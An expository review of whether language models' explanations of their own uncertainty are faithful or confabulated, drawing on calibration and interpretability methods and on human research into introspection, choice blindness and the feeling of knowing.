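# Whether Language Models' Explanations of Their Own Uncertainty Are Faithful or Confabulated

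## What it means for an explanation of uncertainty to be faithful

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. They make factual mistakes, and they can also state how sure they are of an answer and why they doubt it. Researchers want to know whether these statements come from whatever made the model unsure or are produced like any other likely-sounding sentence. This question belongs to the study of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no consensus on what "metacognition" means for a language model.

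Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of a reserve goalkeeper who played a few league matches in the 1950s. The model answers 1931, adds that it is about 40% sure, and explains that records of minor players are sparse. The 40% is a confidence rating, which expresses the model's level of uncertainty, and the remark about records is its stated reason for that uncertainty. Most experiments on models test the level, and evidence that the level is right does little to show that the stated reason is right.

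Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. One answer about the goalkeeper's birth year can't show whether 40% is the right number, because he either was born in 1931 or wasn't. A researcher has to gather many answers that the model marked 40% and count the correct ones. If about 40 in every 100 are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level.

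Whether 40% matches the model's own state is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on when the goalkeeper was actually born. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) measure a model's intrinsic uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly. Confidence in an answer is one minus the share of repeats that contradict it. If four of ten repeats give 1931 and six give other years, the model's intrinsic confidence in 1931 is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4, which matches the stated 40%. A model that gives 1931 ten times out of ten and writes "95% sure" also describes its state well, even if the man was born in 1928. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes".

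We can't tell from either number whether sparse records caused the doubt. The six stray answers could come from a lack of training text about the man, from two players sharing a name, or from well-documented sources that disagree. Yona and colleagues argue that a user cannot learn from a single score why a model is unsure, and that the model should word its doubt differently depending on the cause ("It depends on what you meant by X" or "I do not recall X"). They also warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name, without detecting anything about its own state, and the goalkeeper's case fits that warning well.

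### From text to probabilities

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that components called attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, transform it and add it to the list for the newest token. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts them into a probability for every token it could write next, draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is.

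These probabilities give a measure of confidence that takes little compute. Suppose the model writes 1931 as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.9 and "31" with probability 0.4. The whole year then has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, because logarithms add where probabilities multiply. Here, −0.11 + (−0.92) is about −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. But the measure applies only to a particular string of tokens, so the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "1931" and "I think he was born in 1931". Repeated sampling takes more compute, but it lets researchers count both as the same answer.

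The model generates the "40%" in the same way as the "1931", and it need not compute the figure from the spread of its possible answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the researcher Advait Sarkar's argument that models generate explanations of themselves just as they generate predictions, with no access to information about the prediction process. The claim of no access is too strong, because attention heads can still draw on activations from the question and the answer when the model writes its confidence rating. The model's doubt could therefore influence the rating, but experiments are needed to show whether training has led to this.

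### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer, labels each set by whether the model answered correctly, and fits a formula that predicts the label. The usual formula, logistic regression, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, built probes like this for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, with an average test accuracy of 73.1%.

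Probes only read a model's state, while steering changes it by adding a direction to the activations as the model runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained a direction for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those on a control prompt. One could build a direction for "obscure name" in the same way, add it while the model answers a question about a famous striker, and see whether the stated confidence falls. Patching instead copies activations from one real run into another. If copying the activations at the striker's name into the run about the goalkeeper raises the confidence rating from 40% to 90%, the copied activations caused the increase.

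Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score, stated or internal, separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model states confidence of 90, 70 and 40 on three questions it gets right, and 60 and 30 on two it gets wrong. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher score in all but one (40 against 60), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores assigned at random give 0.5 on average.

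AUROC and calibration measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Halving every rating in that example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order has not changed, but it alters how closely the ratings match accuracy. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, which gives it perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. But in their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

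### Faithful, plausible and confabulated

Most later work starts from the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The explanation "Records of minor players are sparse" is very plausible, but that is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but misleading, such as one that a judge reads alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and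 would fail a strict test.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends the idea of faithfulness from explanations of decisions to reports of internal state, such as "I'm uncertain". To be faithful, a report of uncertainty must match the state or cause it describes, and the model must produce the report because of that state or cause.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser test, which has the merit of being practical to run. An explanation is faithful if reading it helps someone predict how the model will answer slightly different questions. "Sparse records" may do well on this test, since it correctly predicts that the model will be unsure about other minor players and sure about famous ones. But a model could give that explanation only because it had read that language models struggle with obscure facts, and the explanation would predict its answers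 just as well. Predictive value is good evidence that an explanation is accurate, but it doesn't show how the model came to produce it.

An explanation is confabulated when it reads as a sincere account of a process but the model built it from what is generally plausible, not from the process itself. The word comes from neurology, where it describes patients who recount false memories without intending to deceive. Some AI papers use it for any false output, which loses this distinction. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a clear example in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included brainstorming, imagery and revision, as well as reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Human writers describe their work in this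 way, and the training text contains a great deal of their writing.

Confabulation concerns where an explanation comes from, so a confabulated explanation can still be true. Accuracy and causal connection vary independently:

| | The state or cause shapes the report | The report arises without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Faithful. Little text about the goalkeeper left the model with a weak trace of him, and that weakness led it to write "sparse records". | Confabulated, true by luck. The trace was weak, but the model writes "sparse records" after every unfamiliar name. |
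| **Inaccurate** | Distorted. Two players with one name caused the doubt; the model registers the doubt and puts it down to sparse records. | Confabulated and false. Two players with one name caused the doubt, and the model supplies a stock phrase. |

Explanations in the top right cell cause most of the difficulty, because checking them against the facts will not reveal the problem. For example, Lindsey points out that a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. People do this too. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the hypothetical example of someone who correctly guesses that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) because they have read that people generally do.

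### Three kinds of evidence

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers can't directly see whether a reason influenced a model's output, so they use proxies, each with its own assumptions. The easiest proxy to obtain is correlation with an internal measure, such as when stated confidence drops on questions where the model's repeated answers vary. But an obscure name, which anyone reading the question could notice, could both make the answers vary and prompt the model to state low confidence, without either causing the other.

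Interventions give more direct evidence of causation. The researcher steers or patches the model's activations while keeping the question the same, then checks whether the report changes to match. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes how this can mislead. In causal bypassing, the intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported. For example, steering towards "obscure name" might make the model's answers less stable and separately make words like "sparse" more likely. The model's explanation would then look faithful even though the uncertainty didn't cause it. How much an intervention proves depends on how precisely it alters the one state of interest.

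Comparing a model with an outside observer tests whether the model knows anything about itself that others don't. A researcher can give a second model the question and the answer 1931, and ask how sure the first model should be and why. If the second model also says 40% and cites sparse records, nothing in the original reply requires inside knowledge. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used this control on people in the 1970s. A match does not prove confabulation, because introspection and outside inference can produce the same explanation, but it does remove the reason to believe the model introspected.

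All three are harder to apply to a model whose output changes from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' self-explanations, partly because the explanations, like the answers, can vary. This is especially a problem for explanations of uncertainty, because they have to explain the variation between runs, and ten runs of the goalkeeper example may produce several different reasons for it.

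### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition of introspection, which is roughly the loosest sense of the word, requires that a report of one's own internal state be accurate and that a causal process connect it to that state. The elephant poem example does not meet this definition. A model does meet it if it infers from its own rather wild text that its temperature setting is high, because the temperature shaped the text.

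*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) requires introspective knowledge to be something that nobody could derive from the training data. A model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The paper's example is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion, so the statement is probably not introspective. The goalkeeper explanation looks weak by this standard, since anyone who has read about language models could give it.

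Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the thermometer on waking. The subject correctly reports a fever, and the report is causally connected to the state of the subject's body, but the subject has not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Zakharova raises a similar objection in *Missing the Subject*, arguing that a model that judges itself from public text could judge another system from the same text.

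That advantage is a form of privileged access, knowledge of one's own state that an equally informed outsider could not have. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger, which a person knows directly but others must infer from expressions, words or physiological measurements. In their strict version for models, the model can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot.

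Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that privileged access is necessary but argue that it is not enough. They also require a second-order process, in which the model represents something about its own first-order states, the states it uses to do the task. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be accurate and causally connected to the model's state without monitoring that state as such. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and also excludes reports that a model could infer from its earlier output.

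A stated confidence of 40% can be faithful without all of this. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that assessing one's own uncertainty doesn't require anything as robust as introspection. A simple mechanism that lowers the stated number when the trace of a name is weak would satisfy both conditions for a faithful level. A faithful reason requires more, because to write "sparse records" because of sparse records, the model needs some signal of what kind of doubt it has, as well as how much.

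### Why a probe's success is not the model's

Suppose a probe on a model's activations identifies the model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80, while the model's own confidence ratings have an AUROC of 0.60. This would show that the activations contain information that a separate classifier trained on labelled examples can extract. It would not show that the model knows more than it admits, because the later layers that produce the words "40% sure" may not use that information.

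Singh and colleagues argue more generally that reading information from internal states is not enough for introspection, since every computation in a language model relies on internal states, including ones nobody calls introspection, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. Showing that altering the information changes the model's output is not decisive either, because it establishes only that the information has effects. They would give more weight to a signal that generalises across different kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses in hedging or calibration, and that researchers can distinguish from its usual cue. For the goalkeeper, the obvious cue is the rarity of his name. A probe that predicts errors may have learned to detect little more than that rarity, and because its labels were only "right" and "wrong", it cannot distinguish missing knowledge from a confusion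 between two players.

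## How people explain their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, people explain a choice by picking a cause that seems likely to produce that kind of effect, rather than by looking back at how they made the choice, but this feels to them like introspection.

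### Stockings, detergents and a swinging cord

In the best-known study, run as a consumer survey in a shop, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so a better knit or weave could not explain anyone's choice. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

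Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers is weaker than its fame suggests. They guessed that shoppers looked from left to right and didn't choose until the end. If so, a shopper who thought "the last one is as good as any" could honestly deny that position had mattered, even though her rule favoured the right-hand pair. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, judged that the study fails at least one of their criteria for showing an unconscious influence.

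Nisbett and Wilson planned the cause more carefully in their word-pair study. They had 81 students memorise pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising the related pair doubled the frequency of the target word (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave one as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". For some of them that was probably true, since about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it without memorising the pair.

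When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly whether the pairs had any effect, about a third of the students said yes. To check these answers, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight words. For some words, nobody reported an influence even though there was one, and for others, far more students reported an influence than the cue could have affected.

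A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier suggests that even correct explanations can be guesses. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Slightly less than a third eventually, and correctly, credited his hint. But before swinging the cord, Maier had shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

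Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

### Comparing people with outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson compared people who had been through an experiment with people who had not, to find out where explanations come from, which errors alone don't show. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the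 same effect.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest comparison. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a crisis counsellor job, and varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive. Nisbett and Bellows measured the real effect of a fact as the difference in average rating between readers whose files contained it and those whose files did not.

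The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns agree perfectly, 0 means no agreement, and a negative number means they run in opposite directions.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

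On the last three judgements, readers and observers both did badly, and they were wrong in the same way. The observers had no judgement of their own to introspect on, so they must have relied on general beliefs about what makes people likeable or sympathetic. The simplest explanation of the match is that the readers relied on those beliefs too. If the readers had introspected successfully, their reports should have been closer to the real effects than the observers' guesses were.

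The match is less informative for intelligence. Both groups were right, presumably because everyone knows that good academic credentials suggest intelligence, so the readers' accuracy is not evidence that they introspected. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the outline of the situation.

### Objections to the design

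Each correlation in the table covers only five facts and compares group averages, which hide anything that one reader knew about her own case. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made this kind of objection in 1978. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't observe the difference between versions, which served as the real effect. Smith and Miller argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and their reanalysis of the Nisbett and Bellows data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that nothing could refute the theory, because its defenders could dismiss any accurate report as a lucky guess. This objection seems too strong, because the theory would be refuted if people reliably explained their own judgments more accurately than well-informed observers did.

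Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the comparison with observers was confounded. An observer's beliefs about what makes people likeable may come partly from years of noticing her own reactions, so observers and readers could agree even if the readers introspected. This defence is hard to extend to the three judgements on which the readers' reports bore little relation to the truth.

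Peter White published what he called a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson in 1980, and in 1988 he separated the question of whether people can introspect from the question of whether they report causes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) applies a similar distinction to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. It argues that asking shoppers what caused a decision doesn't test whether they can introspect on the decision itself. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it gives little reason to trust people's explanations, because a stated reason for uncertainty is a claim about a cause, which is the kind of claim that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects got wrong.

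In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon tried to specify when verbal reports are reliable. They argued that people can report what they are currently attending to. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 6 aloud might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", which matches the steps of the calculation. But people asked afterwards why they preferred a face or a brand may never have attended to the cause, or may have forgotten it, so they infer one.

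Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this, writing that their studies didn't show that people could never be accurate, for example if an experimenter interrupted them mid-process and had coached them in what to look for. But they would not have accepted "sixty, forty-two" as a report of a process. When an acquaintance told them that he had recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, they replied that this didn't explain how he had recalled the surname. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a process. Both sides expect unreliable answers when someone asks "why?" after the event.

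### Split-brain patients

Group averages can't show that any particular shopper confabulated, because that requires knowing what caused that person's choice. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux could identify the cause in a 1970s experiment with a patient whose surgeon had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He then chose from a set of pictures, picking a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere hadn't seen. He explained without hesitation that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

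This is a very clear case of confabulation, but it is poor evidence about how often healthy people confabulate. There are few such patients, most have had severe epilepsy for years, and surgery had removed the main route by which the true reason could have reached speech. The case does show that someone can give a fluent, specific reason without having the relevant information or noticing that it is missing.

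### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch healthy people giving reasons that couldn't be true. An experimenter showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

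Participants spotted only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The experimenters then interviewed them, told them about the trick and let them sort through the pictures for any that seemed wrong, which raised the total to at most 26%. People caught more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had switched the faces.

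Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman said that he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling, so some trace of the real choice survived. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations on swapped and ordinary trials. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people confabulate on ordinary trials too, but the similarity doesn't establish this. Participants who simply describe what is attractive about the face in front of them will sound the same on both kinds of trial, and on ordinary trials their description may be correct.

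The effect also occurs with taste and smell. Hall (2010) reports that supermarket shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Detection rates vary widely between studies, though, and depend on when the researchers ask. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants caught 18.9% of swaps at once but 60.9% at some point. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught about 10% at once and more than half in retrospect.

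One explanation for that gap is that people notice the swap but don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of people who judged pairs of pictures on a computer, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect swaps but hesitate to report them. If so, many of the explanations were improvised out of politeness and were not confabulation, because people who confabulate believe what they say. But a wider pupil shows only that the brain registered something odd, not that the person knew the picture was wrong.

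Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the reason participants stayed silent. Vogel's thesis at Lund University provides stronger evidence against this explanation, since people still missed false feedback when the experimenter had told them to look for it. Reluctance probably explains some, but not all, of the silence in these experiments.

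Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether better questioning would help. They repeated the face experiment with 30 students, and for one of the three swaps they put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for up to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer led the student back through the moment of choice with questions such as "What happens after this?", without asking why or suggesting any content. Students detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview, against 33% of the others.

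That difference is large but easy to overinterpret. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have given hints, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. The students also spent the interview recalling the face they had chosen before they saw its replacement, while in the ordinary trials they saw the replacement at once. The experiment shows that guided recall helps people remember what they chose. Interviewed students also described how they had chosen ("I look at her globally, then I zoom on the mouth"), but noticing a swap doesn't confirm that such a description is accurate.

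### When people beat the observers

The best recent evidence for introspection comes from a much stronger version of the 1977 control. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models of choice to each person's decisions, so they didn't have to rely on group averages.

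Reported and estimated weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues then showed each participant's choices to observers and paid them to work out the weights. Although these observers had far more information than Nisbett and Bellows's, the participants were still more accurate about themselves than the observers were, which counts as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own criterion.

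These conditions suit introspection, because the screen lists every possible cause and the person weighs them repeatedly. Nobody asked about an influence like the position of a stocking. People were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had looked only at the most important one as a shortcut. Wilson had already accepted in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002) that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that their conscious thinking produces, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about those cases.

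Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about themselves that observers don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. People generally report these contents of their minds well, although the face experiments show that such knowledge can fail within seconds. They report the causes of their judgements poorly, except when they consciously weighed the cause or when the common-sense explanation happens to be right. Someone who says "I'm not sure, because the records are sparse" could therefore be right about the doubt and still be guessing at the reason for it.

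## How people judge whether they know something they cannot recall

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure of recognising it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. It is a person's judgement of how uncertain they are, and unlike a stated reason for the uncertainty, it is easy to check, because a researcher can show them the list. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how accurate the feeling is and trying to work out what produces it.

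### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the method that most later studies use and that researchers have since adapted for language models. A person tries to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they say whether they would recognise the answer. They then take a multiple-choice test on the missed questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, these judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers people would recognise. Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies replicated this result.

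The usual measure of accuracy is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma. It looks at every pair of questions in which the person recognised one answer and missed the other. A pair is concordant if the person had the stronger feeling about the answer they recognised, and discordant if they had the stronger feeling about the one they missed. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and leaving out ties,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

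Suppose someone misses five questions and puts the chance of recognising the answers at 80, 60, 50, 30 and 20%. On the test they recognise the answers they rated 80, 50 and 30%, but not the other two. Pairing each recognised answer with each unrecognised one gives six pairs. The recognised answer has the higher rating in four of them (80 against 60, and 80, 50 and 30 against 20) and the lower rating in two (50 and 30 against 60). So C is 4, D is 2 and gamma is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. A gamma of 1 means perfect ordering, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the order is exactly backwards. Without ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one, so 0.33 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67.

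Real values are often close to that. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, had students rank the questions they had missed by how likely they were to recognise the answer, and then gave them a four-option test. Gamma averaged 0.29 in one experiment and 0.28 in another. The test accounts for some of the shortfall, since people can guess correctly or rule out the wrong options. But gamma was not reliably higher, at 0.34, when the options were removed and the students instead had one second to relearn each answer before another recall test.

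Nelson and colleagues also describe an unpublished comparison that resembles the outside-observer control. They predicted each person's performance on missed questions from how often other people had recalled the answers. These predictions were more accurate than the person's own feeling of knowing, which shows how much of the feeling's accuracy someone could match just by knowing which questions are hard. The result doesn't rule out privileged access, because the predictions pooled many people's results, and a feeling that is less accurate overall could still contain information they lack.

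### Words on the tip of the tongue

In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill studied a more vivid experience, the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a word seems about to come. They read people definitions of uncommon words. People in this state could often report some of the word's letters, its number of syllables or where the stress fell. At the end of each trial, Brown and McNeill revealed the word they had defined and asked whether it was the one the person had been looking for. If it wasn't, they checked these details against the person's own word, when the person could supply it.

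A tip-of-the-tongue state arises by itself and brings a sense that recall is close. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, weak or strong, that a researcher can ask for after any failure to recall. Someone may be confident of recognising "Canberra" as Australia's capital without feeling that they are about to recall it.

Some questions are more likely than others to make people feel that they know an answer they cannot recall. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 62 definitions to 56 people and found that the definitions differed fairly reliably in how often they put a word on the tip of someone's tongue. How well a definition helped people recall the correct word was distinct from how strongly it made them feel, at first, that they knew it. So a question can make people feel that they know the answer without helping them much to recall it.

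### The case for direct access

Hart thought that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an answer is in storage even when they can't retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this to a computer's directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would stop people from searching for things they had never learned, and it would explain why the feeling of knowing is accurate at all.

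Some evidence fits this account. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people learned some items until they had recalled them correctly once and others until they had recalled them correctly four times. When people later failed to recall an item, they had a stronger feeling of knowing it if they had learned it more thoroughly. The feeling predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.40 for the well-learned items and 0.00 for the others. A monitor that detects strong memory traces better than weak ones would produce this pattern, but so would remembering that one had practised an item many times.

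In 1987, Ilan Yaniv and David Meyer reported another result that seemed to favour direct access. People were better at recognising a string of letters as a word if they had earlier failed to recall that word but felt they knew it. Perhaps trying to recall the word had left it partly active in memory. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the effect but suggested that familiarity with the topic could also explain it. A keen sailor will probably feel sure of knowing the name of a navigational instrument, and will also be quick to identify "sextant" as a word, whether or not trying to recall it activated anything.

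### Familiar questions

If people respond to how familiar a question looks, it should be possible to create a feeling of knowing without teaching the answer. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tried this with arithmetic in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). They repeatedly showed people problems such as 23 × 27. Few people know the answers to such problems by heart at the start, but they can learn them with practice. Each time, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was too little time to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they had chosen to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they had chosen to calculate, and correct retrievals earned much more.

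People generally chose well between retrieving an answer and calculating it. But Reder and Ritter had independently varied how often people saw the parts of a problem and how often they saw the whole problem, and familiarity with the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did. This was clearest when a familiar pair of numbers appeared with a different operation, such as addition in place of multiplication. People did not know the answers to these problems, but they chose retrieval as often as they did for the originals.

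*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) provides strong evidence that familiarity with a problem, rather than a glimpse of its answer, drove people's choice to retrieve. The trick problems had left this open, because people might have mistaken them for the originals and begun to retrieve the originals' answers. The study therefore included problems that people saw often but rarely answered. On five of every seven showings of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen, so there was little chance to learn any answer, right or wrong. People knew the answers to only 9.6% of these problems, against 25.9% of the ordinary ones. Yet at the same total viewing time, they chose retrieval equally often for both.

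The same people's choices had gammas of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation. These can't be fairly compared with Nelson's much lower 0.29, because yes-or-no choices produce many ties, which gamma ignores, and because some problems were new while others had appeared more than twenty times. The scoring was also generous, since choosing to calculate almost always counted as correct. Still, people usually made sensible choices without consulting the memory they were judging.

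These snap decisions differ from the judgements Hart studied, which people make after they have searched their memory and failed. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, acknowledge that using one name for both may have caused confusion. In their replication, they recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that it differed between successful retrieval trials and calculation trials within 180 to 280 milliseconds of the problem appearing. That timing is consistent with a quick check of familiarity but is little evidence about slower judgements.

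*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) provides evidence that the feeling of knowing something depends on how familiar the cue is, rather than on direct access to the answer in memory. People learned pairs of words, then tried to recall the second word (the target) when shown the first (the cue). Rating some cues for pleasantness beforehand, which made them more familiar, strengthened the feeling of knowing for targets that people couldn't recall, but had no effect on recall itself. Generating the targets instead of only reading them improved recall but didn't change the feeling. If the feeling came from direct access to the target, we would expect the opposite pattern. The results were less clear in an experiment with general-knowledge questions, because prior exposure to the answers also strengthened the feeling.

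### Whatever comes to mind

Koriat instead proposes an accessibility account, in which people try to retrieve the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell whether what comes to mind is correct, so both right and wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling of knowing.

To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of naming ink colours, the students reported whatever letters they could remember. They then estimated their chance, from 0 to 100, of picking out the string from eight options, and took the test. The average estimate rose with the number of letters they had reported:

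| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 18 | 21 | 40 | 64 | 88 |

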